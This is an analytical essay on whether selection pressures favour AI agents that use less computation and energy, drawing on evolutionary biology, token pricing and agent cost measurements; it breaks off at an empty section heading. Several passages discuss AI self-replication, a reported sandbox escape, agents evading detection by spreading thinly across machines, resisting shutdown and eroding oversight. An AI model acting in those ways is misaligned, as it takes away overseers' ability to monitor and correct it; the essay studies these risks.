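# Does selection favour AI agents that use less computation and energy?

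## What it means for selection to favour economy

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, such as processing invoices or fixing faults in software. Running them uses electricity and costs money. Suppose a company has two agents processing its invoices. Both extract the same details with the same accuracy, but one costs $50 a day and the other $10. The manager who pays for them will probably keep the cheaper one. If enough operators make the same choice, cheap agents will make up a growing share of the agents in use, whether or not anyone planned it.

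Here, selection means a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some variants survive or multiply more than others. Economy means using less computation or energy to complete a given task. It is less obvious that selection favours economy among AI agents than the invoice case suggests. The manager compares bills, which are a poor guide to computation. Real agents are also seldom equally accurate. And a company that saves four-fifths on each invoice may well give the agent other work, which would use more computation.

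### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for whether selection can operate comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differential fitness), and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea. In a 1985 passage quoted in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin reworded the summary so that heredity concerns traits: offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. In this version, any trait that meets all three conditions may be expected to evolve,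 which makes it easier to apply to a single trait such as economy. For economy to evolve, agents must differ in how much computation and energy they use, successors must resemble their predecessors in that respect, and the agents that use less must spread faster.

Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. Selection also does not require scarcity. His example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, selection is occurring. The same can happen in a booming software market. Suppose a population of 100 agents has 10 that are cheap to run and 90 that are expensive, and each quarter operators double the number of cheap agents and increase the number of expensive ones by half. The ratio of cheap to expensive agents then rises by a third each quarter. After two years, the cheap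 agents' share has grown from 10% to about 53%, even though the number of expensive agents has grown about 26-fold and operators have scrapped none. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competitive pressure can exist where nothing is able to adapt, so fierce competition between AI companies does not by itself show that selection is occurring.

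Variation is easy to find among AI agents. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, mentions differences in goals, world models and planning ability. Agents also differ in how much computation and energy they use, depending on the size of the model, the length of its reasoning, the number of attempts it makes and the wording of its instructions. Hendrycks prefers the word "retention" to "heredity", because one generation can resemble the last without anything having reproduced. Even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Levels of computation and energy use may be retained less faithfully, since a developer can keep a successful design and let the new version reason for twice as long.

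Differential propagation depends on everything users want from an agent, and economy is only one of those things. Hendrycks expects more accurate, efficient and adaptable agents to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names the abilities to act autonomously, to automate labour and to reduce the chance of being switched off as traits that could help an agent spread. These guesses are plausible, but no measurements support them. They also allow an agent that uses more computation and energy to spread further than one that uses less, because it gets more done. People disagree about whether the whole process is Darwinian evolution, largely because they disagree about who does the selecting.

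### Four levels at which selection can act

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and training changes them in small steps that each slightly reduce the model's error (gradient descent). Hammond and colleagues call gradient descent the most salient selection pressure on today's powerful systems, yet they also liken it to the development of a single organism. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats updates within a training run only as development and holds that selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages. Dalla Riva's view fits the definition used here better, because an ordinary training run contains one changing model and no population. So if a developer penalises long answers during training and the model becomes terse, the model uses less computation to run, but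 no variant has displaced another that used more.

*A developer's choice among models.* Developers produce many versions of a model. They release some, abandon others, and build successors from the ones they like, by further training or by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Dalla Riva treats these activities as reproduction and measures fitness by benchmark performance, which does not include cost. A developer who selected only on benchmark scores would not favour economical models, and might well favour models that use more computation and energy. Dalla Riva also warns that the assumptions behind the population model suit laboratory populations of tiny models better than commercial markets, where engineers can change the objective and the tasks shift quickly.

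*Operators' choice among deployed agents and prompts.* An operator is whoever puts an agent to work. Operators choose among finished models and write the prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Business Standard's *Enterprises face a reckoning in their AI costs* reports that companies are capping their AI spending and dividing work among large, small and open-source models, which is called model orchestration. Selection at this level acts on deployments and prompts, which can be copied in an afternoon. A prompt that asks for one-line answers, for example, lowers costs without changing the model. Operators' choices do not always favour economy. *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 Silicon Valley executives were promoting heavy AI use as the mark of a high-performing employee.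 By July this had fallen out of favour because costs had risen without a matching rise in productivity.

Software that copies itself can spread without a buyer. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model might reproduce. The one that uses the fewest resources is copying its own weight file, but the copy is exact, so no new variation arises and the lineage cannot evolve. Hintze also had very small models write a program that trained their offspring. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring programs were exact copies. The rest contained fatal errors. When Hintze added stretches of text that the program never executed, a harmless error appeared there and later generations inherited it. It is not yet technically or economically feasible for a full-sized model to reproduce by teaching its offspring.

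Selection can still occur when copying is exact. Suppose two different models each copied their own files, and one could run on cheaper machines and therefore in more places. Its share would rise until the other model disappeared. Selection would then stop because only one model would be left.

The speed of adaptation depends on where the variation comes from. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mechanisms in a mathematical model. With fixed inherited behaviours, adaptation can take arbitrarily long if the best behaviour starts out rare. When individuals pass on what they have learned, the speed no longer depends on how rare that behaviour was at the start. Agents that generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still if they learn well enough. But when they test their variants against the wrong target, extra search only brings them to the wrong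 behaviour sooner. An operator sets a wrong target by scoring agents on cost per answer, whether or not the answers are right.

### Tokens, computation, energy and price

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that average about three quarters of a word. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, as distinct from training it, and providers usually bill inference by the token. Ignoring the fact that input and output tokens carry different rates, three simple products describe a task:

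- price = tokens × price per token
- computation = tokens × arithmetic operations per token
- energy = operations × energy per operation, plus a share for cooling and idle machines

Computation, energy use and price all depend on the number of tokens, which is why people confuse them. The other factors vary independently. Operations per token depend mainly on how many of its weights the model uses for each token (roughly two operations per weight), energy per operation depends on the chip and the data centre, and the provider sets the price per token.

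Two recent OpenAI models show that using fewer tokens does not always save money. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a general test run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra needed fewer tokens than Sol for similar performance but still cost more because of its higher rates, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. On the firm's coding test, the two cost about the same at their highest settings despite the difference in rates, and Astra scored two points higher, as the programmer Willison noted on his weblog. If the mix of input and output was similar, Astra must have used about two-fifths as many tokens as Sol on that test. Neither comparison measures the computation or electricity used per token.

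A low price may also reflect a subsidy. A provider can sell below cost to win customers, so the agent with the smaller bill may be the one that uses more computation. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense-management firm Ramp, told the trade publication IT Brew that token prices have been falling mostly because the big model companies are competing with one another (IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*). That competition might lead to technical savings or only to thinner margins, and customers can't tell which from the price. Low energy use is ambiguous too, because moving an agent to a more efficient chip cuts its electricity consumption without changing the agent or the tokens and operations it uses.

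Operators mostly see prices, so when they choose the cheaper agent, they are selecting for low price. This favours agents that use less computation or energy only to the extent that price rises and falls with that use.

### Three separate claims

People who say that the market will make AI more economical may mean any of three things.

One meaning is that **selection lowers the cost per completed task**. This is everything spent, including on failed attempts and checking, divided by the number of tasks done correctly. It can fall without selection, for instance if better chips make every agent cheaper in the same proportion. Selection lowers the average only when cheaper variants become more common relative to more expensive ones. With a cost-conscious operator, this happens once the savings exceed the cost of fixing the cheaper variants' extra failures, which is the idea behind the break-even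 rule.

Another meaning is that **selection favours small systems**, which doesn't follow from the first. A large model may finish in one short attempt what a small one does in ten, and sometimes the cheapest arrangement uses both. *Cum pot companiile reduce factura AI cu până la 99%*, an article on the Romanian financial site Financiarul, gives an illustrative calculation in which processing 1,000 invoices costs about $30 with a top model and $0.30 with a small one. If a larger model redoes 300 failures, the total is $3.90. Assuming the small model makes the first pass at $0.30, more than nine-tenths of that bill goes to the larger model. Kharazian also sees little sign that Ramp's customers are retreating to small models. He compares them to people who are still buying Ferraris, which have become very cheap.

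The boldest claim is that **selection lowers total consumption**. In the made-up population described earlier, agents that use less computation rose from 10% to 53% over two years. If each of them uses one unit of computation a day and every other agent uses five, average use per agent falls by 37%, but total use rises about thirtyfold because there are so many more agents. The growth rates are invented, but the two quantities are also moving apart in practice. Ramp's data show companies' AI spending growing more slowly while the number of tokens they use keeps climbing. *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026), a Fortune article based on the consultancy's advice, describes cheaper models arriving together with bigger bills. Neither spending nor tokens measures energy, so these reports don't establish what has happened to electricity use. When the efficiency gain itself causes some of the extra use, economists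 call this a rebound effect.

### Robustness, interpretability and oversight

An AI agent can also save computation or energy by losing something its operator did not mean to give up. When selection on one trait changes another that varies with it, biologists call the change a correlated response. Three properties of AI systems might change in this way.

A robust agent stays correct and safe when inputs are unusual, hostile or different from its training data. Robustness may require spare capacity that ordinary tasks never use, or several models that check each other's answers. Hendrycks notes that a group of models is more accurate than a single one, but running five models of the same size takes about five times as much computation as running one.

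Interpretability is how well people can understand why a system produced a given output, either by examining its internal workings or by reading the reasoning it writes down. Writing down reasoning uses tokens, and analysing a model's internals takes extra computation. A more compact system might do the same work in a way people find harder to follow.

Oversight means that people or other models check deployed systems and can intervene. Each check takes staff time or more inference, and it appears to produce nothing as long as nothing goes wrong. In a hypothetical story by Hendrycks, human overseers examine an AI's output carefully at first, but after months or years with nothing to correct, companies remove them to be more efficient.

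## Finding out who or what does the selecting

In the invoice example, the manager who paid for the agents also decided which one to keep, so every dollar saved counted. Often the chooser and the payer are different. An employee with a company account pays nothing for a long answer, though they have to wait for it. A researcher ranking models on a benchmark may never see a bill, and a program that copied itself onto strangers' computers would use their electricity. Selection favours agents that use less computation and energy only if the selector cares how much they use, or if that use limits the number of copies. One therefore has to find out what decides which agents spread before asking whether the cheap ones are spreading faster.

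### Competition or breeding

Hendrycks expects competition to determine which AI designs survive. Companies and armed forces adopt whatever works best, and those that hold back for safety lose ground to rivals that don't, so human intentions matter less and less. His other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build altruistic ones. This could happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations and an AI generation might last only minutes.

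Efficiency is only one of the traits that Hendrycks expects to help an agent spread, and one of his examples suggests that it may not matter much. The first web browsers displayed static pages. Chrome and its contemporaries added video, tabs and extensions, users moved to them, and Microsoft eventually gave up Internet Explorer. A reputation for slowness did hurt Internet Explorer, but users noticed slowness directly. They had much less reason to care how much computation a browser used if the pages loaded promptly.

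He also says that an agent that has become part of a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. Such dependence can protect an expensive agent from a cheaper rival. Suppose the $50-a-day invoice agent is so closely tied to the accounts system that replacing it would take $100,000 of staff time. The $10 agent would save $40 a day, so the company would need almost seven years to recover the cost of switching, and few managers would make the change.

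Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too. In many breeds, people killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating, and the dogs became meek. Other breeders selected for aggression and produced fighting dogs. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that selection occurs in both cases, but think the difference is crucial to which traits it produces.

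They test for domestication as biologists commonly do, by asking whether humans control reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. In their view, AI systems have so far been fully domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. GPT-5 did not come about through GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since an army that bred AI systems for lethality would also have domesticated them in this sense.

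Boudry and Friederich seem to me to have the better of this argument as far as economy is concerned, because

 competition alone does not settle which costs count. A breeder of racehorses spends freely on feed and a smallholder does not, though both have competitors. Economical agents will come from breeders who watch the bill.

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which people breed towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which they simply keep the animals they like. A manager who cancels an expensive agent at a budget review is selecting unconsciously in this sense, even without a plan to breed cheaper agents. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that humans can act only on "external and visible characters". A manager can see what an agent costs, but not how it would behave in a situation that hasn't yet come up.

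Law can change which costs breeders take into account. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer in a fiercely competitive industry because passengers, regulators and courts made accidents expensive. The settlements after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. If AI operators had to pay for the harm their agents did, an agent that used less computation would have to save them more money than its extra failures cost. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses that nobody can list the possible failures in advance.

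Copying between companies can hide selection. In the standard Darwinian case, traits pass from parent to offspring, but companies also borrow from competitors. If one developer finds a way to run a model with less computation and every rival adopts it within months, computation per task falls across the industry while market shares stay the same. Market shares alone would give no sign of selection, but it might still have occurred among techniques, with the more efficient one displacing the older one.

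### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

*Evolvable AI*, a paper published in PNAS in April 2026, similarly distinguishes two kinds of evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, the two evolutionary biologists and AI researcher who wrote the paper, think current techniques are moving AI from the first towards the second.

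One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that this is still breeding. Humans chose the two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench and Polyglot, that largely determine success. On this description, the breeders reward solved problems and ignore how much computation an agent uses. A modified agent that used twice as many tokens to solve one more problem would count as an improvement.

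Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Breeding cows for milk did not make them better at escaping, whereas developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets humans control other species. Boudry counters that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. Computational economy looks more like milk yield than like intelligence, but a model that needs less memory can run on more machines, including unmonitored ones, so selection for economy could weaken control without making any system more intelligent.

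They also disagree about what happens when there are many selectors. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and his co-authors say that this resembles ecology more than breeding. A developer may select for docility, then a platform for engagement and an attacker for offensive ability. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without a central programme, and the results diverged because they wanted different things.

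That reply is weaker for economy than for temperament. People want different things from dogs, but they all have to buy dog food. Likewise, a hobbyist and a bank may want different agents but both prefer a lower bill, so their separate choices favour economy. Selection can favour the opposite at a later stage, though. A platform that profits from long conversations has a reason to keep the more talkative model, as long as the extra revenue exceeds the cost of the tokens.

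PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's objections, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose an agent fails catastrophically once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 500 tasks has about a 95% chance of showing nothing wrong. If the agent uses less computation because it skips a check that would have prevented the failure, the trial will show the saving but probably miss the risk.

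Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this is a danger but not that it is new, since breeders worked for millennia without knowing any genetics. He also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Many AI products are temporary assemblies of models that start up for one task and then disappear. Such a product can come to use less computation and energy when an engineer replaces one of its parts. Selection may then be acting on the parts, or on the rule that assigns work to them, which counting "agents" would not reveal.

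The most concrete disagreement is about how near the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but say that the abilities make uncontrolled evolution possible. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay raised the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. But escaped agents would evolve only if they left differing copies, some of which spread faster than others.

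Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the distinction into something an auditor could check. They would look at whether a system can

- create new instances of itself,
- pass on prompts, memories, tools or code,
- generate variation, for example by rewriting or merging its parts,
- come under selection from rewards, benchmarks, engagement, market performance, survival or evasion,
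- reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records showing which version came from which. They have not tried the scheme on a real deployment, but the records would help show whether selection favours economy if they also included how much computation and energy each version used and why someone kept or dropped it. If developers dropped versions for low benchmark scores and the survivors happened to use less computation and energy, the reduction would be a correlated response to selection for higher scores.

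AI systems could also become the breeders. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers evolution in which a system's traits depend on how successfully earlier systems designed and propagated their descendants. Boudry and Friederich argue that such selection would not be blind, since the designers could plan ahead. Whether it favoured systems that use less computation and energy would depend on the designers' goals. With a fixed amount of computation available, a system that aimed for many descendants would have reason to make each one use little of it, while one that aimed for a single very capable successor might devote all of it to that successor.

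### An agent can economise without selection

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent that reasons well and can change its own behaviour will tend to cut waste, even without breeders or competitors. His reason was that almost any goal takes space, time, matter and energy to achieve, and whatever an agent wastes is no longer available for its goal. Omohundro calls the tendency to cut waste a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something counteracts it. To be efficient, the agent should move resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each.

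This argument applies even without a population of agents. A single agent with no rivals, copies or successors might have 1,000 units of energy to prove as many theorems as it can. If it finds a method that halves the energy needed for each proof, it can prove twice as many theorems. It therefore has a reason to adopt the method, even though selection has nothing to act on. Boudry and Friederich also treat such arguments as separate from arguments about evolution.

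The two processes can look identical from outside, though. Suppose half the agents in a population use 10 units of computation per task and the other half use 4, for an average of 7. If selection increases the second kind's share to three quarters, the average falls to 5.5. The average also falls to 5.5 without selection if the shares stay equal but the first kind cuts its use to 8 units and the second to 3.

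The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates the two:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

z is the computation an agent uses per task, w is the number of successors it leaves (counting itself if it survives), and w̄ is the average of w. The first part of the sum measures selection, because the covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative when agents that use less computation leave more successors. The second part measures how far successors differ from their predecessors, where E is the average over the population. In the example, selection accounts for the whole fall of 1.5 units in the first case and for none of it in the second. The average alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so an investigator needs to know how common each variant is and how much computation each one uses, at two dates.

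Omohundro's argument applies only to an agent that has a goal, is worse at achieving it when it wastes computation, and can reduce that waste. Many present systems may not meet these conditions. Boudry doubts that current language models have lasting goals of their own. A model that gains nothing by stopping early does not have the reason to save computation that Omohundro describes.

An efficient agent can still consume a lot of energy. Omohundro derives a drive to acquire resources from the same premise, because the theorem prover can also prove more theorems if it has more energy. It would have good reason to halve its energy use per proof and then look for another 1,000 units of energy.

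### Replicators without a breeder

The simplest evidence about unsupervised selection comes from molecules. In 1967 Donald Mills, Roy Peterson and Sol Spiegelman published an experiment with the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. They put the RNA in a test tube with building blocks and the enzyme that copies it, then repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, shortening the interval between transfers. Molecules that were copied faster made up more of each sample. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and the ability to infect bacteria, and it was being copied much faster.

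Short molecules won because they took less time to copy, and they used less material only as a by-product. The experimenters set the timetable but did not pick out short molecules, and building blocks were not scarce, since each new tube held a fresh supply. The molecules could lose most of their genes and still be copied because the experimenters supplied the enzyme and there were no bacteria to infect. The same molecules would not have worked as viruses in living bacteria.

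Tierra, a program that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, did something similar with software. Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that copied itself in a block of computer memory, and he let random errors alter the copies. The programs competed for memory and processor time. When memory filled up, the system deleted programs, generally the oldest first. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved that exploited the parasites.

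One short program, unlike the parasites, could copy itself unaided. It had just 22 instructions and needed 146 processing steps to reproduce, while Ray's original needed 839, almost six times as many. Needing fewer steps led to more births rather than lower total consumption, because the computer allocated all its processor time whatever the programs were like.

Ray could also change whether selection favoured short or long programs by changing how he shared out processor time, without anyone choosing individual programs. If every program received the same amount, short ones had the advantage because they could finish copying themselves sooner. If the allowance grew in proportion to length, size made little difference, and if it grew faster than that, long programs had the advantage.

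Tierra's programs were far simpler than a language model, and Ray gave them the ability to copy themselves from the start, so they were very different from AI agents living wild on the internet. Boudry and Friederich expect that such agents, if they existed, would compete for computing time and money. Tierra's parasites suggest that an agent could reduce its own computation by leaving the work to somebody else's machine. It might then have a small program and still cause a great deal of computation.

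Attempts to remove these agents would add another selection pressure. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If defenders searched for stolen computing by looking for unusually busy machines, the agents that used the least computing power on each machine would be the hardest to find. These agents might come to use very little on each machine but still take more overall by spreading to more machines.

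### When competition rewards spending

Biologists have long had an explanation for why animals are not all small, slow and frugal. In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), the mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that when some of the available energy is unused, an organism can benefit from capturing more of it as well as from using it sparingly. If two species are equally economical, the one that is better at tapping new sources will have the advantage. Lotka concluded that selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things as long as there is an unused supply. The ecologist Howard Odum later developed this idea into what he called the maximum power principle. Lotka added that when the supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that makes the most economical use of what it captures.

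Whether a frugal or a wasteful replicator makes more copies can depend on the energy supply. Suppose the frugal one captures 10 units of energy a day and needs 1 unit per copy, while the wasteful one captures 30 and needs 2. The wasteful one makes 15 copies a day and the frugal one makes 10. If the supply shrinks so that each can capture only 10 units a day, the frugal one still makes 10 copies but the wasteful one makes only 5, even though neither's efficiency has changed.

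In *Evolution and Escalation* (1987), the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued that competitors and predators are the most important agents of selection in the history of life. As predators became better at breaking shells, for instance, many snails evolved thicker, better-armoured shells. Armour, strength and speed all take energy. An animal without them would save energy but might be eaten where predators are common. On this view, frugal species last longest where enemies are few, or where there is too little energy to support powerful ones.

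Hendrycks says that evolutionary arms races waste resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors. This is some reason to doubt that competition makes AI agents efficient. If a company doubles the computation behind its trading agent and its rival does the same, both may end up in the same competitive position as before with bills twice as high, and neither can safely cut back unless the other does too.

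These cases suggest that the two most important conditions are whether more energy or computing power is available and whether a rival can gain by using more.

| | No rival gains by outspending | A rival gains by outspending |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply limited** | Economy has the clearest advantage, because each unit saved can support another copy. | Agents must spend enough to keep up with rivals, and selection favours savings elsewhere. |
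| **Supply can expand** | Fast growth has the advantage, and economy helps if it speeds up copying. | Capturing and using more energy has the advantage, even at some cost in efficiency. |

For AI agents, energy use affects reproduction through money. A company with a fixed monthly budget for processing routine invoices is close to the top left of the table, since the value of a correct invoice doesn't depend on how much computation a competitor used to process one. A company with plenty of investors' money, competing for customers who always want the most capable agent, is close to the bottom right. The same company can move between these positions, as many did in 2026 when they capped their AI budgets, and an agent that was becoming more common before the cap may become less common afterwards.

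## Measuring the cost of a completed task and finding when the cheaper agent wins

A company with a fixed budget for processing invoices has good reason to keep the cheaper agent, but it must first work out which one that is. An agent with a low price per token may still cost more if it reads the same documents repeatedly or fails so often that somebody has to redo its work. The company therefore needs to know the cost per completed task, including failed attempts and checking. It also needs to know how much harm a wrong invoice does, because that harm can outweigh the savings from a lower cost per task.

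### Counting the tokens

At each step of a task, an agent's model reads its instructions and the record of everything done so far, then chooses an action, such as opening a file. The result is added to the record, and the model reads the whole record again at the next step. *FlowPlan* (2026), which proposes a cheaper design for coding agents, explains that token use therefore grows with both the number of calls to the model and the amount of text repeated in each. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, an agent that takes 20 steps ends up with a record of 100,000 tokens but has read 1,050,000 in total. An agent that takes 40 steps reads 4.1 million, almost four times as many.

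Bai, Huang and colleagues measured this in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (COLM 2026). They gave eight models the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model tried each task four times, using the same agent software. The average task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding puzzle answered in one go. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer steps, but any agent that works in this loop has to reread its record.

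The cost of running the same model on the same fault varied widely. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. An operator who tries two agents once each could easily pick the wrong one. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

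All eight models also used more tokens on the 100 faults that none of them fixed than on the 230 that all of them fixed. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models have no reliable way to recognise a hopeless task and stop. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that failed attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average. At that ratio, an agent that completes 80 tasks out of 100 at $1 each spends another $80 on the 20 it fails, which raises its cost per completed task to $2.

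To get the bill right, an operator has to count several kinds of tokens separately. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) sets out one method:

- Price fresh input and cached input separately. Cached input is text the provider has processed before and charges less for.
- Count reasoning tokens, which the model generates before its answer, only once, since the provider already includes them in the output.
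- Include every retry.
- Add any surcharges. GPT-6 Astra's input rate doubles and its output rate rises by half when a request exceeds 272,000 input tokens, so an agent with a long record can move into a more expensive tariff.

Counting only the text of the answer would miss most of the output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens made up a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens in benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. Other costs may not appear on the model provider's invoice, such as paid search services, rented computers for testing code, and checks of the results by people or other models. Business Standard also lists data preparation, security and integration with existing software.

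### Converting tokens into money and energy

Two models can both use mostly cached input but differ in which tokens account for most of the cost. Bai and colleagues found that cached input accounted for most of both the tokens and the cost with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a different pattern at the list prices of Kimi K3, a later model. At low reasoning effort, cached input made up 89.9% of the tokens but only 26.8% of the cost, while output made up 3.6% of the tokens and 53.6% of the cost. Halving the cached input would cut the total cost by about 13%, and halving the output would cut it by about 27%. An operator who pays Kimi's prices therefore has more reason to look for an agent that produces less output than for one that rereads less input.

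A raw token count also overstates how much computation an agent uses if the agent rereads a lot of cached text. *FlowPlan* notes that caching lowers the bill without reducing the number of tokens the model processes. But caching does reduce computation, because the provider stores the results of its earlier work on the text and reuses them.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites measurements by the research group Epoch AI, which found that inference uses roughly 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on model size. At those rates, a 500-token answer would use 0.05 to 1 watt-hour. One watt-hour would run a 10-watt light bulb for six minutes. If the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning first, the reasoning and answer together would use about 1 to 21 watt-hours.

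These rates suit a chatbot better than an agent, which reads far more than it writes. Models generate output one token at a time but can process many input tokens at once, so applying the output rate to millions of input tokens would greatly overstate the energy used. A company that runs a model on its own machines can measure the energy with a power meter instead. If a workstation draws 200 watts for six minutes per attempt, each attempt uses 20 watt-hours. If one attempt in five fails, that comes to 25 watt-hours per completed task, before adding cooling and idle time.

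Electricity is such a small part of the price that operators have little financial reason to use less of it. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one watt-hour costs a hundredth of a cent. At Astra's output price, a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents, or 250 times as much. Astra may use more energy than the older models behind the estimate, but even at ten times the top of the range, electricity would be only 4% of the price. A provider could halve its energy use and barely change its costs. Choosing agents by price still favours those that need less time on expensive chips, which usually also saves energy.

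### Price per token and price per task

A task can become more expensive even as the price per token falls. If a new model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. This is one reason firms' AI bills have risen while token prices have fallen. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

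Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the problem by pricing whole benchmarks, multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the token prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best value when they were released, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and for competition, they attributed about a threefold annual fall to better algorithms. Their evidence is weakest for the kind of work agents do. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified rests on only 13 data points and is compatible with anything from a rise in price to a 32-fold annual fall.

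Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record score rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose the price of inference falls to a tenth, but the next small improvement in the score takes a hundred times as much inference. Running the record-holding model then costs ten times as much. An operator whose invoices are no harder than last year's can pay less each year, while one who always uses the best model pays more.

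Energy use has probably fallen more slowly than price. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that models became 3.1 times as energy-efficient between 2023 and 2025 on unchanged hardware, or about 1.8 times a year. Better chips would add to that gain, but they would have to improve very quickly for energy use to fall as fast as the price of reaching a fixed score.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 list prices to study the whole range of models on sale. Adjusted for quality, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of any given model fell by only about 7% a year. The improvement came from new models that were more capable than the old ones but cost about as much, so customers who stayed with an old model gained little. The quality-adjusted price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

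Zhu could not establish whether the price per completed task rose or fell. Some versions of the index go up and others go down, and all their margins of error include no change. The token counts come from a single round of measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu also had to use for earlier months, so the index misses any change over time in how many tokens a model uses. Zhu withdrew a per-task result that appeared in an earlier version of the paper. This leaves untested a separate estimate from Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models behind that estimate.

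The factor of 5 to 10 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who tracked the best-value models, while the 40% comes from Zhu, who tracked the market as a whole. An operator who tests new models and switches whenever a cheaper one is good enough might see savings closer to the factor of 5 to 10. An operator who never switches will save almost nothing, and that operator's agents will not have been selected for economy.

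### The break-even rule

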